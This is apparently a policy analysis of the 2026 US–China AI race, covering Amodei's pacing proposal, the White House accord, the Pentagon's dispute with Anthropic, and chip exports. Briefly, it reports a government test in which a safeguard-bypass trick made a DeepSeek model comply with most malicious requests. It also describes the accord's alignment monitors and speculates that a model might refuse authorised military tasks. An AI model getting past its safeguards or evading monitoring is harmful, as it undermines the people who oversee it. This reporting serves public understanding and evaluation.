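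Anthropic also makes a safety case for the first version, arguing that a close race pressures companies to release models with less testing and makes governments hesitate to regulate. The paper also argues that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When CAISI, the American government's testing centre, used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

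Someone who wants a long slowdown has good reason to support this plan. With a 24-month lead, the United States could stop for a year and still be a year ahead, even if China made all its progress without copying American work. But the paper does not recommend slowing down, so its plan has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's: the lead adds no safety unless a government is later willing to give up part of it.

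Critics think that trying to widen the lead makes the race more dangerous. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead would make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. He also says that Amodei never explains how a better model would lead to military dominance, which also requires factories, energy, minerals and trained engineers.

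The New Indian Express applies the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a country that is behind may sprint while the leader pauses. On the newspaper's reading, the sprint ends when that country comes to fear a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips does not end it. The newspaper complains that Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI incidents with Beijing. Its reading is fair as an account of China's motives, but a country short of chips can't sprint very far, and Amodei could reasonably want to work on both China's fears and its chip supply.

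Beijing's response gave the critics some support. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a Cold War playbook. It quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, who said Amodei wanted China's cooperation in pacing AI while openly seeking to hold China back and widen the American lead.

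Slowing down and keeping a lead can go together, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles while they were still rivals. But China has little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it in second place, and Amodei's plan offers China little in return beyond a lower risk of disaster.

Chinese officials acknowledged some dangers of AI. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi* reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article that weekend naming Anthropic's Claude and an OpenAI model as new threats to cybersecurity. Fear of American AI could make China want limits on AI or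 better AI of its own.

Others suspect the plan mainly serves Anthropic. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. He does not want such a company to decide how fast everyone goes. Export controls would deprive its Chinese competitors of compute, and an industry-wide speed limit would tend to keep the leader in front.

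Anthropic would also bear some of the cost, since the leading company has the most sales to lose if new models come more slowly. Its interests are a good reason for somebody else to set the limit and check compliance, but they are not evidence of whether the United States has three months to spare.

One objection came from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese competitor DeepSeek, who wrote in a post that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. He also felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the models that replaced him even if he slacked off. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) says the post went viral. Liu speaks only for himself, but American companies give much the same reason for continuing.

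### The replies in America

The heads of rival American companies backed Amodei within two days. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and TVN24 adds that none of the three took up the essay's demands about China.

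Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding abilities in this way would reduce the US lead less than any other form of slowdown, but it would also give safety researchers the least extra time.

President Trump rejected the idea on 13 September. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic CEO籲AI放緩發展，惟美國須保持優勢* (2026) reports that he also accepted the need for some guardrails but complained that negative forces were stirring up the issue. He published his post about a conspiracy the next day.

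Trump didn't say how much of the lead a slowdown would use up. Amodei had proposed a slowdown in which the United States stayed ahead throughout, so Trump needed to argue that the lead was too small to give up any of it, that the government could not stop a slowdown once it had begun, or that any loss was too much. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman tried to appeal to a different ambition by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

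Some of Trump's supporters had long seen Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would favour it over its competitors. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) also reported that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, told reporters that limits on chip sales had not slowed China's progress. If Huang is right, export controls cannot give the United States the bigger lead it would need for a long slowdown. But he was arguing for his own company's sales, and IFP's figures suggest that China would be further behind if it could not copy.

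Other opponents thought any slowdown would benefit China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, praised Trump's instincts. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, which attacked the earlier employees' letter, argued that nobody could verify a pacing agreement inside China, so in practice it would slow only the United States. This is a serious objection to a long pause or a treaty, but a much weaker one to a short pause, which the United States can take without losing its lead even if China never slows down.

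### From the essay to the White House accord

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, the Associated Press reported, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

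Regardless of its outcome, the suit exposes a weakness in the second step of Amodei's plan. An agreement among competitors to release better products more slowly looks a lot like what antitrust law exists to prevent. A law setting the same limit for every company would avoid the problem, but Congress had not passed one.

Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, China's leader, on 24 September, and officials from both countries had planned to discuss the risks of frontier AI beforehand, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). The visit produced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline doesn't slow AI development in either country, but it could help keep each government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

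On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed for the companies. The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes:

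- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and asked for "tremendous self-regulation". The accord has no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". At the signing, Trump repeated that the winner would take everything and that there would probably be no second place.

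On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Safety standards rose, at least on paper, although the president had rejected a slowdown. Legislators in California and New York had dropped outside audits from their frontier AI laws, but six companies now promised to accept them. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, went further. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own staff, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside groups. The president believed that the winner would take everything but still endorsed audits, presumably because he did not expect them to cause much delay.

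Companies can abandon voluntary standards, and the auditors' first reports will be better evidence of compliance than the signatures. Development does not seem to have slowed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 eight weeks after its chief executive called for slower progress, and the model scored above the earlier trend. The company may have tested the model for longer than it otherwise would have, but the release date alone can't show that.

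In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate, and that the company speeds up the race by trying to lead it.

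The accord covers parts of the first three elements, which cost a developer money and perhaps delay it by a few days. It includes neither of the last two, which could cause delays of months and are the only ones that would require the United States to give up any of its lead.

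## What have Washington's own conflicts cost the American AI effort?

Washington's conflicts over AI wasted time and money in 2026, but there is little sign that they slowed the companies building frontier models. The Pentagon spent much of the year removing Anthropic's models from its systems, yet Anthropic's revenue more than quadrupled between February and July. Chip policy could do much more harm. If Nvidia sold China as many advanced chips as some analysts have considered, the United States might lose three or four months of its lead.

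### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior Pentagon leaders a memorandum, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. He told them to approach risks "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Suppliers would have to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, because the department could not work with models "months or years old".

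Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days. A supplier that signed would have no say over how the military used its model within the law.

Anthropic was already an important supplier. Until shortly before the dispute, its Claude was the only large language model that the government allowed on classified projects, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic*. Judge Rita Lin writes in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and that in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

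That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on how the military used Claude. The company gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. Dario Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do with information about Americans, so a promise to obey the law would not protect them from mass surveillance.

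Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. If the company did not accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would mean treating it as too dangerous to use. Alternatively, he might treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

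Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

### What the Pentagon could fairly ask for

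The Pentagon's best argument is about who should command the armed forces. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and neither voters nor Congress gave Anthropic a role in military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said that at a meeting in December 2025 its leaders proposed that the military call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer under missile attack can't wait for a software company's permission. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war.

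These are all good reasons to buy from someone else. Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. But the government did much more than end a contract.

| Measure | Whom it affected | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Every agency that used Claude | Lin ruled against it in August |
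| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Any company that does business with the military, even in its unrelated work | Lin ruled against it in August |
| Designation under a defence procurement law (section 3252) | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin ruled against it in August |
| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | An appeals court upheld it in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

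Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. The government's whole justification was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. The government did not challenge Anthropic's evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It instead cited a lack of trust, which Michael had linked to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said he thought they were "very close".

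The appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the 2018 law. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the department considered authorised. He had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

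Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The two courts also described the technology differently. Lin found that the two limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Katsas relied on the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Both can be accurate, because Anthropic's training influences what Claude will do regardless of what the contract permits. A later version might refuse a task the Pentagon needs, and other developers' models could do the same. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, so they might catch such a refusal, though no test can cover every situation in a war.

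On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

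Michael has not softened his position, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's products were "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, and asking who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". Those prohibitions are much broader than the two limits in Lin's account.

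### How each side used China

In his January memo, Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote of a "lead over our adversaries", but he never named China. He and Trump didn't name it when they announced the punishment either. They argued that a private company must not dictate to the military, an argument that doesn't depend on the United States having a rival in AI.

The Pentagon's supporters can easily make a China argument, though. CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance* points out that Chinese law requires companies to support the state's objectives. A Chinese general doesn't have to negotiate terms of service with DeepSeek. If an American commander had to negotiate with a supplier, and the supplier objected during a war, a better American model might be less useful than a worse Chinese one. This is a reason to want suppliers who accept the military's terms, but it doesn't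 justify stopping a contractor from using Claude to write software for a bank.

Anthropic's defenders mentioned China far more often. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* noted that the Pentagon had not designated DeepSeek a supply-chain risk. Cole McFaul, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Axios that the government would lose access to some of the country's best models. He wrote elsewhere that a White House serious about leading in AI "wouldn't try to kneecap a top frontier lab". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute feared a chilling effect on innovation that would give Chinese companies an opening.

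The comparison with DeepSeek is a little unfair, since the Pentagon and the Navy both forbid their own people to use it. But such a ban is milder than a designation, which also restricts the department's contractors.

McFaul made the case at greater length with two CSET colleagues, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco, in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2 March 2026). They had examined thousands of procurement requests from the Chinese military, which wanted drone swarms, software to help officers make decisions, deepfake tools and ways to target satellites, often on short deadlines. Many of these projects resemble American ones, so the analysts think the advantage will go to whichever military gets working systems to its forces faster. To do that, they argue, the Pentagon needs closer relationships with frontier AI companies, including having their engineers work in the field. This is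 why they found the failure of the talks with Anthropic "so concerning".

Procurement requests show what an army wants, which may differ greatly from what it has. Bresnick and colleagues acknowledge that China's army has little combat experience and lacks much of the data it would need to train military AI. Their research is good evidence that China is competing hard in this field, but it can't show how far the break with Anthropic set the United States back, because the essay appeared three days after Hegseth announced the designation.

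The essay also doesn't say which side should have given way. It says that AI systems must become more reliable before commanders can trust them, which is close to Amodei's reason for refusing autonomous weapons. But it lists Hegseth's order to clear away bureaucratic obstacles among recent steps towards reform.

### What damage can anyone measure?

Within about two weeks, more than a dozen federal bodies had cut off Claude or begun to. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. NASA ended at least some of its access, but according to news reports that Lin cites, it was deploying Mythos, Anthropic's more powerful model, by April.

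Anthropic lost little government revenue relative to its size. By July 2026 its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2% of that. All its government contracts together bring in under 1% of revenue, according to its IPO prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

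Private customers were a bigger concern. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. The reporter Barbara Booth wrote in March that defence contractors were dropping Claude. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

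Anthropic predicted much larger losses, telling the court that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue if the government enforced its measures in full. By October it said the blacklisting had already cost it billions, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. No court has confirmed that figure.

The government never fully enforced its measures. On 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers had also told her that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, a much narrower restriction than Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. On 5 March Amodei (2026) had written in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not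 affect the vast majority of customers. Anthropic had good reason to play down the damage when addressing customers and to emphasize it in court.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* puts the company's annualised revenue at about $14 billion in February and $47 billion by the time of the confidential filing, before it passed $65 billion in July. These figures project a full year's revenue from a shorter recent period, and Weiss Ratings warns that Anthropic may count some revenue that its competitors would leave out, but there is little doubt that revenue rose. The quarrel may even have helped, since Claude became the most downloaded free app on Apple's US chart the day after the break.

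Anthropic might have grown faster without the designation. But it was already short of compute to serve its customers, so if a contractor left, it could probably have sold much of the freed capacity to someone else. Investors were not deterred either. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, which Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* calls the largest amount any listing has raised.

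The prediction that Chinese companies would benefit has not come true in any obvious way. DeepSeek's American downloads rose 20% in a day after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract, but a one-day jump is weak evidence of who gained in the end. American businesses do use Chinese models, mostly because they are cheap.

Anthropic's research did not visibly suffer. More than eight months after Hegseth's announcement, the company released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's index.

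The military's own losses are harder to assess. It had used Claude for longer than any competing model, and kept using it in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. In early March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. As of mid-September, it expected to finish moving its classified work off Claude by October, about a month late, and was starting to use replacements adapted for the military, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The switch took engineers' time away from new systems. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total loss, or a test of whether the replacements perform as well.

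A department that can buy from every leading company except one should rarely be far behind the best model, because the top-ranked model changes every few months. By the spring of 2026 the Pentagon had plenty of choice. CSET notes an Associated Press report on Pentagon agreements with seven large technology companies to put AI into classified systems.

Hacking is the main exception, because Mythos was unusually good at it. The National Security Agency kept using the model, which limited the harm but also made the designation harder to explain.

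The slowest damage may be to trust. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions could discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers openly. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the designation a power play aimed at destroying the company. She also reports that OpenAI, when it announced its own Pentagon agreement, claimed to have obtained every safety term Anthropic had wanted and more. If OpenAI was right, the Pentagon accepted the same limits it had punished Anthropic for seeking. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his staff.

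The seven agreements suggest that companies are still willing to sell to the Pentagon, but they can't show whether the companies have become less willing to tell it when their models aren't ready for a task.

### Selling chips to the rival

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the American government taking a quarter of the proceeds. America's lead over China is largest in compute, and large enough sales would help China narrow it.

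Separately published figures allow an estimate of the possible effect. Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100s, or about a third of China's compute, which implies that China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory.

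If China would otherwise have ended 2026 with the equivalent of three million H100s, those sales would double its compute. On the think tank IFP's figures, halving a country's compute sets it back a little over three months, so doubling China's should move it forward by about as much. If China would otherwise have had two million, the sales would multiply its compute by two and a half and move it forward a little over four months. By comparison, a safety law that adds 1% to developers' costs delays them by about three days if their spending triples every year.

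The figure of three million Nvidia chips sold is an assumption, and the estimate of smuggled chips could be off by half or more. Chinese companies would also need enough data centres to run the chips, and Beijing might prefer them to buy from Huawei. But if China otherwise had three million chips, even a tenth of the assumed sales, or 300,000 chips, would shorten the American lead by about two weeks, which is more than most paperwork rules would.

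If the controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry, as Chan argues, selling it H200s might keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and leave Huawei with fewer customers. But Huawei produces so much less computing power than Nvidia that this benefit would take years to outweigh the compute that China received at once. Someone who expects a long commercial rivalry can reasonably accept that exchange, but it is much harder to defend for someone who believes, like the president, that the winner will take everything.

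Military analysts are among the critics. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick use the Chinese army's procurement documents to argue for tighter limits. They wrote before a House committee was due to discuss a package of chip bills on 22 April 2026, and counted dozens of related measures.

The administration has also allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200 to China while tightening its rules on Chinese companies that rent chips elsewhere in Asia. Reports about a suspected Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive led House leaders of both parties to back new limits. The reports raise a question about one company's security, but they do not show how many chips China obtained or what it did with them, and they do not change the case for limiting sales.

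### Can the agencies keep up?

The Commerce Department does much of the government's practical work on the race with China, through export controls and CAISI's tests of advanced models. Smugglers will get more chips through if the department has too few inspectors, and the government will learn late, or not at all, what a new model can do if there are too few testers.

Smuggling is the clearest sign of weak enforcement. By Epoch AI's estimate, catching a tenth of the smuggled chips would have kept compute equal to about 66,000 H100s out of China. But the controls date from 2022, so the present administration isn't entirely to blame for the smuggling. A larger staff would also still have to find chips that had passed through several countries. Z.ai's reported delays suggest that the controls still had some effect despite the smuggling.

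The record on testing is better, since CAISI kept up with the main Chinese releases of 2026. But it relied on a single small benchmark for Kimi K3. More staff and computing power would help it avoid that, although good tests are hard to design at any budget.

Companies have a different complaint, that they can't tell how the government decides. Export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June, and the Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions. CSET's Mina Narayanan commented on a TechCrunch article about how little the public knows about how the government evaluates and approves such models, including Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

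While it lasted, this decision held back American AI more directly than any state safety law had. It may still have been right, because a government that discovers a serious danger after a release has to act fast.

### What has Congress's inaction cost?

Congress has argued about AI for years without passing a general law on it. The preemption bills are the best-known failures, but the lack of a law also affects national security, because officials who have no law designed for a problem use laws meant for other purposes.

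Both of the year's biggest confrontations with Anthropic fit this description. Hegseth used supply-chain laws, one of which Congress had passed out of concern about attacks on military computer systems, to punish a disagreement over contract terms. The Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners, to deal with a model that officials considered dangerous. Improvised uses of a law are likely to lead to lawsuits and reversals because nobody is sure how far the law reaches. Two federal courts have already disagreed about Hegseth's use of the supply-chain laws.

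Congress could also have settled the dispute itself by deciding how much human control a weapon needs and what the government may do with AI and Americans' data. Anthropic would then have had less reason to write limits into a contract, and the Pentagon could have answered that the public's elected representatives had already set them. A University of Oxford (2026) commentary on the dispute says such gaps in the rules for military AI existed before this administration and will outlast the controversy.

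A clear law might not have prevented the break. Amodei could still have judged Claude too unreliable for a use that Congress permitted, and Hegseth could still have resented a supplier who said so in public. Congress has also acted on defence, and Bresnick and colleagues credit the 2026 defence authorisation act with several provisions to speed up military purchasing.

There is also no evidence that the lack of a federal law has slowed frontier developers. Their best models improved faster in 2026 than before, and many people in the industry would say this was partly because Congress left them alone. State legislators are glad that Congress failed to override their laws. Gridlock has probably harmed safety and predictability more than speed, so it is a poor example for someone who worries mainly that China will get ahead.

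### Waste, disagreement and the order of priorities

A country with no rivals would still argue about autonomous weapons, chip sales and surveillance. Such arguments take time, but they are worthwhile if they keep the government from making a serious mistake. It makes more sense to count a step as dysfunction only if it would have been wasteful whichever side was right.

Hegseth's ban on commercial activity meets that test. Even if a supplier should never restrict lawful military use, the military gained nothing by scaring contractors away from using Claude in their civilian work. The Air Force's short-lived warning to contractors also meets the test, because anyone who acted on it immediately did so needlessly. Ending the Pentagon's contracts does not, since a buyer who thinks a product is unsuitable should stop buying it.

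The dispute over chip sales to China is mostly a real disagreement, but repeatedly changing course can combine the drawbacks of selling and restricting. China gets some of the compute, and its companies still have good reason to build their own chips in case Washington changes the policy again.

Officials who invoke the race have not always put it first. Hegseth had ordered that the newest models reach the military within 30 days, but he preferred losing a leading supplier to accepting its two limits. That may be good judgement if control over weapons matters more than a slightly better model, but it still put something else ahead of speed. Trump let Nvidia sell chips that could help China catch up, and his Commerce Department forced two of the country's most advanced models offline because it feared what hackers would do with them.

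Anthropic made a similar choice. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of China in AI, including military AI, but he refused two uses that the American military wanted. Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

Each of these decisions gave up some speed, or some of the lead, to control a supplier, earn income for an American company, protect against hackers or uphold a moral limit. Governments and companies have to make such trade-offs, and some of these may have been wise. But an official who has made them can't consistently tell a state legislator that the country can't spare the three days it might lose to a reporting law.

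## Does a foreign rival settle domestic disputes, and should it?

Foreign rivals seldom settle American disputes. A threat from abroad can bring the two parties closer on how to treat the rival, but in recent decades it has done little to make them agree about anything else. Whether a rival should settle a dispute depends on whether the dispute is mainly wasting time or helping the country avoid a mistake.

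### Why a threat might unite a group

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *The Sociology of Conflict* (1904) that a fight makes a group concentrate its forces. In peacetime its members can pursue different interests with little harm to the group. In a war, bringing them together for each new task would waste time and energy, so the group centralises. Simmel thought this explained why war and despotism often go together.

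Simmel thought that conflict could divide people as well as unite them. In peacetime, people who disagree can avoid each other and leave the matter undecided, but a fight pushes them so close together that they must either tolerate each other completely or separate. A family under attack may become united for years or break up for good. Groups at war also tolerate little dissent, and a small group may gain strength by expelling members who waver. Simmel added that because unity often fades once the enemy has gone, it can be politically shrewd to make sure the group has an enemy.

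Lewis Coser, who developed these ideas in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), agreed that groups in constant struggle tend to suppress their internal conflicts, but thought that a looser society could benefit from having many. People who oppose each other on one question may be allies on the next, so the society doesn't split along a single line. He considered a conflict dangerous when the two sides no longer share the values on which the system rests. Most American disputes over AI are not of that kind. For example, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn fought over state AI laws, but both accepted that the Senate would decide.

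Stein's *Conflict and Cohesion* (1976) reviewed research from four disciplines and concluded that outside conflict unites groups only under some conditions. The group usually needs some unity to begin with, and its members have to believe that the threat endangers them all and that acting together would help. The AI race meets these conditions poorly. A Chinese lead would affect a chipmaker, a novelist and a soldier very differently, and Americans disagree about whether acting together means dropping safety rules or keeping them.

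### Do Americans rally?

The best-known evidence for the theory is the rally effect, a rise in the president's approval rating during a crisis abroad. George W. Bush's rating rose by 35 points after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Gallup's *History Shows Attack on Americans in Libya Could Spur Rally Effect*. His father's rose by 20 points at the start of the 1991 Gulf War, and John F. Kennedy's by 13 during the Cuban missile crisis. Ratings can rise even after a failure, as Kennedy's did by five points after the Bay of Pigs invasion.

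Most rallies are much smaller. *The Rally Round the Flag Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, a review of the research, finds that only wars and other spectacular events consistently produce large ones. The effect also depends on how much the opposition criticises the president. Morris (2026), in *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, found clear jumps in approval during only a handful of conflicts since the Second World War.

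The 2026 war with Iran did not produce a rally. *War with No Rally* (2026), from the University of Maryland, puts President Trump's average approval at 41% just before the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and 39% by the ceasefire of 7 April. *The myth of rally round the flag* (Cassier, 2026), published in May, describes a poll in which 73% of Republicans supported his handling of the war and 90% of Democrats disapproved. By August, support for the war itself was at its lowest since the early days of the fighting, according to *Trump's approval holds at record low* (Lange, 2026).

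If a war did not bring the parties together, a race measured in months of AI progress probably won't either. Even a large rally in presidential approval would only weakly support the China argument, because people can approve of a president and still oppose his policies. Many Democrats who approved of Bush in autumn 2001 still opposed his tax policy.

### Warnings about China and party divisions

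The parties agreed more about foreign policy during the Cold War than they did afterwards, and people often cite this as evidence that a common enemy unites Americans. But in the same decades the South was moving to the Republicans and Congress was changing in ways that strengthened party discipline, so the loss of a common enemy may not be the only reason agreement declined. The political scientist Rachel Myrick therefore studied particular crises instead of whole eras in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021).

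Myrick began with speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2017 about 30 countries that had at some time set off a security crisis for the United States. A computer program predicted each speaker's party from the words of the speech, and she used its accuracy to measure how far apart the parties were. It was right about 73% of the time on average, and only about one percentage point less often during a crisis with the country in question. That small drop came from crises in the first half of the twentieth century, and it mostly disappeared when she accounted for changes that affected all countries at once.

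Next she compared how Democrats and Republicans rated the president in 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012. During a crisis, the gap between their ratings narrowed by the equivalent of about three or four percentage points of approval. Half of that effect was gone by the next survey, usually a week or two later. In election years the gap was about six points wider.

Her last study was an experiment on 2,500 American adults in June 2019. A fifth of them read nothing, and the rest read a warning about China based on a real intelligence assessment. Half of the readers saw it attributed to nonpartisan experts and half to the Trump administration. When the warning was attributed to experts, the partisan gap in how threatening people found China was about a third as large as among those who read nothing. When it was attributed to the Trump administration, the gap was twice as large as in that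 group, because Republicans became more worried and Democrats did not.

Neither version made supporters of the two parties like each other more. On a 100-point scale, people who read nothing rated their own party 53 points higher than the other one. Reading the warning reduced that gap by about two points, which could easily be chance.

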